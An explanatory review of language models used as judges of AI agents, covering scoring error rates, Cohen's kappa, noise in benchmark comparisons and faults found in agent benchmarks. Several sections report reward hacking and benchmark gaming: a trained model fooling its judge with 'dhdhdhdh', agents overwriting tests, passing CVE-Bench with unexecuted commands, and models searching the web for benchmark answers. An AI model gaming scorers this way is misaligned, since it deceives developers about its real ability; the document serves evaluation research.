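# Language models as scorers of AI agents: objections and validation evidence

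## How a language model scores an agent, and what makes the score valid

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a company's database. Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed, the actions it took, what its tools returned and any reasoning it wrote down. Developers often measure an agent's success rate by giving each trajectory to a second language model and asking whether the agent completed the task. Researchers call the second model a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The main alternative is a state check, a program that compares what the agent changed with the result the task's author expected, without calling any model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls any such scorer a "grader" and the trajectory a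 "transcript".

Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes developers using benchmark scores to choose training data and to decide which version of a model to release. Scoring errors can therefore affect both decisions.

### One forbidden cancellation, two verdicts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline's customer-service desk. One language model plays the customer. The agent under test answers, and it can look up or change reservations only through a fixed set of tools. The agent has a written policy on which cancellations to allow. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may cancel, while economy and basic economy passengers need travel insurance that covers their reason. The cancellation tool does not enforce these rules, so the agent has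 to apply them before calling it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a run on the successor to this benchmark in which a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool, the database records the reservation as cancelled, and the conversation ends politely.

A state check compares the final database with the one the task's author marked as correct. Since the agent should have refused, the correct database is the original one. The reservation has changed, so the run fails, even if the conversation was pleasant. Yao and colleagues multiply two scores, each 0 or 1, so a zero on either fails the run. The first score comes from the database comparison, and the second from checking whether the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, such as a refund amount.

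Im's judge received the customer's reason for making contact, followed by the messages, tool calls and tool results. Each tool result was cut after 600 characters, and the middle was removed from any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. The judge's prompt contained neither the correct database nor the airline's policy. On that evidence the run looks like good service, because the customer wanted a cancellation and got one, and the judge passed it.

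So the judge must work out the right answer from the conversation, whereas the state check already has that answer and doesn't use the conversation. Adding the policy to the prompt would give the judge the rule, but it would still need to find the booking date, cabin class and insurance status in the tool results and apply the rule correctly.

The state check can be wrong, though. Yao and colleagues concede that a match with the expected database may be necessary for success but not sufficient. For example, an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent breaks the policy but still leaves the database in the expected state. Anthropic describes the opposite error, in which a run failed its evaluation as written although the agent had found a better solution for the user.

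*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, also lets a task's author require that a customer's phone service works at the end, that particular tool calls appear in the trajectory, or that a plain-language statement holds, for instance that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. A person or a model has to read the conversation to check a condition like the diagnosis, because comparing database fields cannot settle it.

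### Where judges came from and why developers use them

Language models first served as judges of chatbots, whose open-ended answers had no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of the practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected about 3,000 expert votes on the answers, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (January 2024) showed screenshots of an agent's browsing to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and asked whether the agent had finished the task. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (April 2024) did the same for web and phone agents in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, and the best three of their four judges matched the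 reference verdicts in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. A judge of agents has to establish whether something happened rather than which answer people would prefer, so good agreement with human preferences is weak evidence that a model can judge agents.

The most obvious reason to use a judge is that it saves time and money. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), three experts reviewed the work of three coding agents on 55 tasks. The first round took about 58 hours of human time and settling the disagreements took another 28.5, or roughly half an hour per run. Im paid $0.64 for 240 verdicts from a small model and $6.96 for 240 from a much stronger one. State checks are easy to run but take a lot of work to write. Yao and colleagues had to word each customer's instructions so that only one final database was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to find the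 ambiguous ones.

That kind of care may not be enough on the open web. He et al. wrote 643 tasks for 15 live websites and could give a stable answer for only 22.3% of them. The rest required things like summaries, had too many correct answers to list, or concerned flight prices and other facts that change. Xue, Qi et al. (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark, and found that 47% either were impossible to carry out by then or had an outdated reference solution. A check tied to a particular web address or page element can also break when the owner redesigns the site.

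In a live service, nobody has written down in advance what the database should look like after a given customer's call, so there is usually no expected state to compare with the actual one. Developers most need a judge in this setting, but they also have the least to check it against.

### The forms a judge can take

Judges differ in how much of the run they read and what they can compare it with. The simplest judge reads only the task and the agent's final answer. That can be enough if the agent's only job is to give an answer, such as the price of an order. In the airline case, this judge would miss the breach unless the agent reported it.

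Final-answer judges often get a reference answer as well. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of simulated websites, used GPT-4 to decide whether an agent's answer meant the same as the reference, and 39 of the 40 decisions checked by hand agreed with human judgement. The task was narrow, since 49 of the 82 examples that needed GPT-4 had a date or a length of time as the answer, so the model mostly had to match different formats, such as "Nov 3, 2022" and "2022-11-03". *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later set of more tedious web tasks, keeps this method for text answers and adds a state check, which inspects chosen page elements after the agent has acted.

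A reference solution helps with harder material too. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so 14 times in 20. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning cut the count to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut it to 3. In some of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was grading.

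A full-trajectory judge reads the steps as well as the result, which helps only if the model can use the extra evidence. He et al. found that their judge agreed with people on 75.3% of runs when it saw only the last screenshot and on 85.3% when it saw all of them. Pan et al. found no such benefit in preliminary tests, which they attributed to the trouble models then had with long inputs. Most of their experiments used the last screenshot and a list of actions.

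Another option is to give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to mark one by one. People can write it, as Zhuge and colleagues did with 365 requirements spread over their 55 coding tasks. Xue and colleagues' judge, WebJudge, writes its own:

1. From the task description, the model extracts the key points a successful run must satisfy, such as a restaurant's location and its minimum rating.
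2. It rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those at or above a threshold.
3. It gives a verdict from the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing message because Xue and colleagues found that such messages often contained invented claims. When a model writes its own rubric, the weak point is the writing step, because a model that misreads the task there will mark the run against the wrong criteria.

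Finally, the judge can itself be an agent. Zhuge and colleagues' version examines the files a coding agent produced, and they report that it took about 98% less time than their human review. In the airline case, a judge with tools could look up the reservation and its booking date instead of relying on a shortened transcript that might omit them.

### Reliability, validity and error rates

Reliability is whether a scorer gives the same verdict again under the same conditions. Construct validity is whether a score measures the quality its users take it to measure. A judge that passes the forbidden cancellation ten times out of ten is perfectly reliable but wrong every time about policy compliance. The same ten passes might be defensible as a measure of whether the customer left satisfied. Validity therefore depends on what people claim the score measures as well as on the scorer.

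A scorer's false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, and its false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it fails. Measuring either rate requires knowing which runs truly succeeded. In practice, human reviewers usually decide this, and they make mistakes. In a study by Zhuge and colleagues, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their assessments before they conferred.

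Suppose people review 100 runs, pass 80 and fail 20, and a judge then scores the same runs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People fail | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and people agree on 76 + 6 = 82 of the 100 runs, so raw agreement is 82%, only two points higher than if the judge had passed every run without reading it.

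Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two raters after removing the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. People pass 80% of runs and the judge passes 90%, so p_e = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which the judge that passes everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

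This judge fails 4 of the 80 good runs, a false-fail rate of 5%, and passes 14 of the 20 bad runs, a false-pass rate of 70%. Some authors divide by all runs instead, as in Im's "false pass" column, where the same 14 mistakes would appear as 14%.

Kappa can stay low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts fall on one side. Im's two human annotators labelled 120 runs for policy compliance, met to align their criteria, and labelled the runs again. Their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306 because both annotators called more runs compliant the second time, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The four counts in the table are more informative than any single figure computed from them.

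Raw agreement also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the judge keeps the same two error rates. Its agreement with people would be 82% on an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time, but 43% on one that succeeds 20% of the time. The same error rates would also shrink the gap between the two agents' scores from 60 points to 15. If an agent's true success rate is s, the judge reports a rate of 0.95s + 0.70(1 − s), or 0.70 + 0.25s, so the stronger agent would score 90% and the weaker one 75%.

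## What pre-training and reinforcement learning researchers object to

Even when a scorer's error rates are the same for every agent, its errors shrink the measured gap between two agents. Pre-training and reinforcement learning research give reasons to expect worse. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and the people who run it use benchmarks to separate models that are nearly equal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model can learn behavior that a flawed score rewards. Named researchers have made the reinforcement learning objection, while the pre-training objection is mostly an inference from how developers work.

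### Close comparisons need a steady scorer

Training two large models just to keep the better one costs too much for most teams. They train small models on the candidate datasets instead, compare benchmark scores, and use the winning dataset for the large run. The case against letting a judge produce those scores goes like this:

1. The candidates may differ by only a point or two, so random variation can pick the wrong dataset.
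2. A fair comparison holds every model to the same answers, and it stays useful only if the team can score next year's model in the same way.
3. A judge adds variation of its own, applies a standard nobody can fully inspect, and eventually gives way to a newer model.
4. So a judge is a poor instrument for these comparisons.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) quantify the first premise in *Signal and Noise*. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a single model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. Using small models trained on 25 different datasets, they measured how often the better of two small models predicted the better of two larger ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation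 of 0.79 with how often the prediction was right, while neither signal nor noise was predictive on its own.

Scores fluctuate during training by more than many of the differences people care about. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of models with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. A scorer that adds its own variation makes those differences even harder to detect.

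One remedy for noisy benchmarks that Heineman and colleagues tested was to measure how much probability a model gave to the known correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On Minerva MATH, a mathematics benchmark, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6, and small models' scores predicted the larger models' ranking 90% of the time, up from 51%. The remedy can't be used to evaluate agents, because an agent's trajectory has no single correct text whose probability could be measured. The study's benchmarks cover knowledge questions, mathematics and code, though, and it doesn't measure how much noise a judge would add.

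Lambert gives some figures on this noise. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, ran each benchmark three times on 14 models and recorded the standard deviation. It was 0.22 points for MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test), 1.24 for AlpacaEval (in which a judge compares chat answers) and 1.48 for GPQA (a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers). Sampling a model's answers can evidently produce that much noise without any judge. Averaging ten runs moved one coding benchmark from the noisy group to the most stable one, so if noise were the only problem, a team could reduce it by paying for more runs.

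### Opaque, replaceable and trained on the same text

With an answer key, anyone can trace a disputed score to a particular question. With a language model as judge, the closest substitute is the explanation it writes, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the process behind such explanations an opaque black box. The survey also warns that verdicts can drift as developers update the model, so a June version might mark down an answer that a March version accepted.

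*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) gave the same machine-learning research proposals under the same prompt. If a team had used these scores to keep the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have changed 37% of its selection with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Random variation probably explains only part of this, because the models were fairly consistent when they scored a proposal twice.

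The updates failed in different ways. The new Qwen judge was mostly more lenient, which a team can correct by adjusting the scale. If a new judge ranks the proposals in a different order, no adjustment of the old scores can recover that order, and the team has to score everything again. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were nearly useless for choosing between them. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading only the justifications would have had little reason to suspect a fault. The same Mistral judge could still tell good work from bad on a set of code-review items, so teams need to test a new judge on their own kind of task.

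When a new judge changes a score, the change is also hard to interpret. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that the new judge may be more accurate or may just have different biases, and the score alone doesn't show which. They tested six judge upgrades on three sets of paired answers. Only the upgrade from a very small Qwen model to a somewhat larger one brought a statistically reliable gain, and only on two of the three sets.

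A team can always keep using an old judge if it is an open-weight model, but not always if it is hosted. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, notes that several providers' model names can point to different models over time. One provider withdrew a judge between the Portuguese and English halves of the study, so that judge has no English results. A team can protect itself by storing its trajectories and rescoring all of them with the new judge, which is cheap at the prices Im paid. This doesn't help with published scores whose trajectories nobody released.

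Shared training is a separate worry because it would be a problem even with a judge that never changed. Judges and agents learn from overlapping text, and sometimes from each other's output. If both have learned the same error about how a refund works, the agent will act on it and the judge will pass the result. The judge would then miss the mistakes that the agent is most likely to make.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The models were right 70% to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of cases, whereas two judges of that accuracy with independent errors would agree on about 60%. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide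 about as much information as two independent votes.

Adding judges therefore helps less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from one small judge, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. Because all of these results compare judges with one another, they make it plausible that a judge shares errors with the agent it scores but don't show it directly.

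### What scoring errors do to a comparison

The earlier calculation of one judge's pass rate extends to any pair of error rates. Let s again be the true success rate, a the false-fail rate and b the false-pass rate. The judge passes the successful runs it doesn't wrongly fail, plus the failed runs it wrongly passes, so the reported pass rate q is

q = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + s(1 − a − b)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) give the same relation in terms of sensitivity (1 − a) and specificity (1 − b). For two agents with the same error rates, the leading b cancels when one subtracts their scores:

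q₂ − q₁ = (1 − a − b)(s₂ − s₁)

The gap between two agents in the judge's scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. For agents A and B in the table below, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.5 points in the judge's scores.

| Agent | True success rate | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 30% | 62.5% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 30% | 69.0% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 50% | 72.5% |

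A smaller gap takes more runs to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), separating A from B would take about 385 runs per agent with a perfect scorer and about 830 with this judge. Running that many is expensive but possible, and the better agent still scores higher on average.

The errors also inflate the scores of weak agents more than those of strong ones. Lee and colleagues show that the judge overstates any success rate below b / (a + b) and understates any rate above it. With the rates for A and B, this threshold is about 86%.

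Agent C is a more serious problem. It succeeds exactly as often as A, but it describes its failures confidently and the judge passes half of them. C therefore scores 10 points above A, even though the two succeed equally often, and also scores above B, which is the better agent. Running more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Such a false gap equals (1 − s) times the difference in false-pass rates, so it is largest on hard benchmarks, where most runs fail. If A and C each succeeded on only 10% of tasks, the false gap would be 18 points.

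Much smaller differences in error rates can reverse a close comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a product change that raises the true success rate by two points, to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good outputs and fails 95% of its bad ones. If it passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs, the measured success rate falls by 0.25 points. Pre-training teams often compare models this close together, and for them unequal error rates are a bigger threat than noise.

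### Why optimisation favours the bias

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy objected to using language models as judges in reinforcement learning. He argued that because a judge has billions of parameters, it will give high scores to some worthless outputs. Reinforcement learning tries many outputs and reinforces those that score well, so it is "almost guaranteed" to find the worthless ones. Karpathy concluded that a judge may work as a reward for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

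Karpathy recalled a training run in which a model learning mathematics suddenly began to get perfect scores from the language model judging it. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as fully correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy expects the retrained judge to have other weaknesses. His account is an anecdote, and the details of the set-up are unpublished.

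Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + systematic bias + noise

Noise varies from one verdict to the next in ways the model being trained can't influence, so it averages out over many attempts. Bias depends on features of the output, such as its length or tone, that the model can produce again. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training in which the bias term keeps rising while true quality stays flat or falls.

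A model can learn the bias rather than the task, even though success usually earns more, partly because an algorithm can learn only from differences between attempts. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the push towards a behaviour is its effect on the average reward multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is how often the behaviour occurs. The push is therefore weak when a behaviour almost never occurs, because the algorithm has few examples of it to compare with other attempts.

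Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a hard task and writes a confident closing message in half of both its successes and its failures. The judge passes 95% of the successes, 50% of the failures with a confident message and 30% of the other failures.

- Succeeding raises the chance of a pass from an average of 40% to 95%. The push towards success is 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.026.
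- Sounding confident raises the chance of a pass by 20 points, but only in the 95% of attempts that fail, so by 19 points overall. The push towards confidence is 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.048.

Success earns almost three times as much reward as a confident tone, yet training initially reinforces tone nearly twice as strongly. This effect fades once nearly every message is confident, because the attempts then barely differ in tone, while success still earns extra reward. An output like "dhdhdhdh" is more dangerous because it passes however bad the work is, so a model that has found it gains no further reward by solving the problem.

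The factor that shrinks benchmark gaps, 1 − a − b, also affects training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a scorer's errors are random, the model improves if the factor is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. The paper's experiments on Python programming, with errors added artificially, showed the same boundary. Its theory predicts that as long as the factor is positive, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends up.

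*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance. A model's best average score on unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. Most of these settings had only one training run, but the small loss fits the theory.

These results don't refute Karpathy's objection, because it concerns errors a model can trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that when errors follow a pattern, neither the overall error rate nor the factor 1 − a − b reliably predicts how training will go. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their 58 studies that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time on ordinary outputs could still be a bad reward if the other 5% includes an error the model can easily repeat.

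### Choosing by score is a weaker form of the same pressure

Many developers never train against a judge but use one to choose between prompts or models. This also favours candidates that benefit from the judge's biases, because the top scorer is likely to be better than average and also to happen to benefit more than average from those biases.

Suppose a judge scores 20 prompts whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the judge's bias varies independently with a standard deviation of 3. Once repeated runs have averaged out the noise, the scores have a standard deviation of 5. If they follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 9.3 points above average. Quality and bias contribute to this apparent gain in proportion to their variances, 16 and 9, so about 6.0 points are real and 3.4 are bias.

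Selection was worthwhile in this case, though the developer would overestimate what it achieved. Selection is weaker than training because it can use only the bias already present in the 20 prompts, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs based on the ones that scored well. A team that repeatedly rewrites the winning prompt and selects again moves closer to training, but a few rounds may do little harm. Zhang and Yang revised proposals against a judge for six rounds and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge.

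Benchmarks and training are also becoming harder to separate. Lambert says that AI companies work to raise their scores on around 50 favoured evaluations, and that training and evaluation increasingly share code. Lambert concludes that benchmark design for agents now "inherits all of reward hacking". If the same judge supplies both the reward and the final score, a model that has learned to exploit the judge will appear to have improved.

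### One kind of object, two research communities

Gehrmann makes the general case for treating reward models and evaluation metrics together. A reward model scores outputs during training, and an evaluation metric scores them afterwards. Both estimate the quality of generated text, and both can rely on features that merely accompany quality, such as length or a confident style.

Researchers who study evaluation metrics and those who study reward models rarely cite each other's work. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total. The method was crude, since it assigned a cited paper to a field when words such as "metric" or "reward" appeared in the title or abstract, but it is good enough to show a large separation.

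Gehrmann also shows how the separation can lead researchers to overlook existing methods. One team built a benchmark for reward models and concluded that difficult translations called for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters. On translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the version people preferred 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse on translations into English, so it wasn't better overall, but it was an obvious comparison to make.

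If judges and reward models are the same kind of object, evidence of reward hacking is relevant to anyone using a judge on a benchmark. But benchmark judges aren't necessarily all equally unreliable, because a judge is under much less optimisation pressure than a reward model if the agents it scores weren't optimised against it. Gehrmann accepts this difference and recommends that the fields share methods but not use the same scorer for both training and evaluation. The recommendation rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

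### Replies to the objections

The most practical reply is that someone still has to score tasks without a checkable answer. He and colleagues could give a stable answer for fewer than a quarter of their tasks on live websites. Without a language model judge, researchers would have to pay people to score the rest, or measure only the tasks with fixed answers.

Fixed answers and rule-based checks also go wrong. Lambert gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions whose answer key names oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth. Oganesson doesn't occur naturally, and scientists expect it to be a solid. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. They also cite an attack that found wrong solutions that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming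 benchmark. The reinforcement learning objection therefore applies to programs as well as judges, although a program's mistakes are easier to reproduce and repair.

People make mistakes too, so a judge can match them without being perfect. How close it comes depends on the task. On a set of technical-support answers, Yang and colleagues found that the best judge's kappa was 0.62, against 0.56 for human raters. On PandaLM, which compares general-purpose answers, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92. Pointing to human error works well against a demand for perfect scoring, but less well against the worry about optimisation, because a judge can be used far more often during training than any person could. Optimisation can also be a problem with human reviewers. Gehrmann cites research finding that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect.

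A biased judge can still rank agents correctly, which is the best reply to the pre-training objection. If the error rates a and b are the same for every agent and 1 − a − b is positive, the judge preserves the order of the agents' true success rates. Schultzberg makes the same point about product changes, where equal errors only rescale the measured effect. Equal errors are plausible for two versions of one model that differ slightly in training data and write similarly, but less plausible for agents from different developers or when a new prompt changes how an agent reports its work.

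Equal error rates may also be implausible when one agent is much more capable than the other. Gupta and Joshi report that a scorer without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, so its false-pass rate was 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one. If the false-fail rate were 5% for both, a weak agent that succeeds 50% of the time would score 63.5%, and a strong agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score 90.2%. The scorer would rank the agents correctly but turn a 10-point lead into one of almost 27 points.

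## What benchmark construction standards require of a scorer

Error rates that differ between agents often come from identifiable faults in a benchmark, such as a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned the known faults into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of scoring errors and their own experience. Four co-authors worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), but the checklist isn't official guidance.

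### Valid tasks and valid scores

The checklist is based on two conditions. A task is valid if agents with the relevant ability can complete it and agents without that ability can't. A score is valid if the scorer passes a run exactly when the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues call this second condition outcome validity, and it is the only one that false-pass and false-fail rates measure. A benchmark with a perfect scorer can therefore still give misleading results if agents without the relevant ability can complete its tasks.

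Two items on the list apply directly to judges. The first is that developers should have evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people. They can get this evidence by labelling a sample of runs, and it answers much of the pre-training objection. The second is that developers should design the judge to resist adversarial inputs and reward hacking. This answers Karpathy's objection but is harder to satisfy, because developers can test only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

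Zhu and colleagues accept that developers can't always remove every fault, especially when they score with judges or software tests. When a fault remains, they want developers to say what they did about it, estimate how much it changes the scores, and report how simple baseline agents perform.

They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had invalid tasks, seven had invalid scores, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The ten were popular benchmarks, not a random sample, and the people who wrote the checklist also applied it. However, anyone can repeat an experiment in which an agent passes by doing nothing. Only one of the ten, WebArena, used a language model as a judge, so most of the scoring faults came from programs rather than language models.

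### What the audit found

Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the policy forbids, as in the airline cancellation described earlier. An agent that sends an empty reply leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct result, so the state check passes it. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. On the airline tasks, a do-nothing agent therefore outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

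τ-bench also has tasks whose expected answer is text copied from the database, and its scorer only looks for that text somewhere in the agent's messages. An agent that prints the whole database passes these tasks, which make up 2% of the airline set and 3.6% of the retail set. Adding the 2% to the 38% apparently gives the 40% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues report for agents that list every possible answer.

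WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a judge without validating it. That is a little harsh, since WebArena's developers had checked 40 decisions by hand, but a check that small can easily miss an unusual input, so developers need to test such inputs deliberately.

The table adds cases from KernelBench (code for graphics chips), SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs), OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications).

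| Benchmark | Scorer | Fault | Effect on scores, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | State check | An empty reply passes when nothing should change | 38 too high |
| τ-bench, airline | State check and text matching | Printing the whole database also passes | 40 too high |
| WebArena | Text matching and a judge | Irrelevant text and empty replies pass | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
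| KernelBench | Tests on random inputs | The inputs never vary in shape or memory layout | 31 too high |
| SWE-Lancer | End-to-end tests | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | State check | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low |
| CVE-Bench | State check | A command passes without running | 33 too high |

Most of these percentages are absolute. According to the paper's main text, the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points, so a true success rate of 20% would have appeared as 53% without it. The abstract gives the reduction only as 33%, which readers could mistake for a third of the overestimation. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are also absolute, as are the τ-bench figures, because they are shares of tasks that an incapable agent passes. WebArena's figures seem to be absolute too. Zhu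 and colleagues label only their headline claim, of errors "up to 100%", as relative.

CVE-Bench's main fault was in how it scored an attack that makes a database pause whenever the attacker's guess about its contents is right, so that the delay reveals the answer. The scorer searched the database log for the command that causes the pause, so an agent could pass by putting that command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This alone inflated scores by 32.5 points. A judge reading the log could easily make the same mistake, since the command appears there. Scoring the attack properly requires checking that the database actually paused.

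### What NIST and Google ask for

In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, said that tasks and scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the models under test. For measurement purposes, NIST counts a violation of that intent as cheating, even if the prompt didn't forbid it and the model was unaware of the violation. In one of its examples, the evaluation company Scale AI found models searching the web for answers to the benchmark questions they were working on. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

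NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. More capable models may also gain more from using loopholes. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

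Google's guidance deals with judges specifically. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes a method with three parts:

1. Score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
2. Compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.
3. Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

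The first two parts amount to the checklist's first item for judges. Giving each judge one criterion also makes sense because it should keep polished writing from raising the accuracy score. A team can treat disagreement between two models as a warning, but agreement doesn't confirm a score because judges tend to make the same mistakes. None of the three parts tests whether an agent can game the judge, which is the requirement NIST stresses most.

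### Unit tests fail the standards too

SWE-bench Verified shows the limits of using tests instead of judges. In each of its 500 problems, an agent is given an issue (a bug report or a request) from a real Python project, and hidden tests then run on the agent's code. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and removing those they found faulty.

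OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults had survived. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found material faults in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the benchmark. The overall share may be higher than 16%, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, but it is probably well below 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed.

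In an earlier review, the research group Epoch AI was more optimistic, estimating the benchmark's error rate at 5–10% and calling it "relatively low". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

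Faults like these favour models that have seen the original solution. One problem's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its written reasoning it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without that memory could write equally good code and fail. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A fixed set of tests can therefore have different false-fail rates for different agents, as a judge can.

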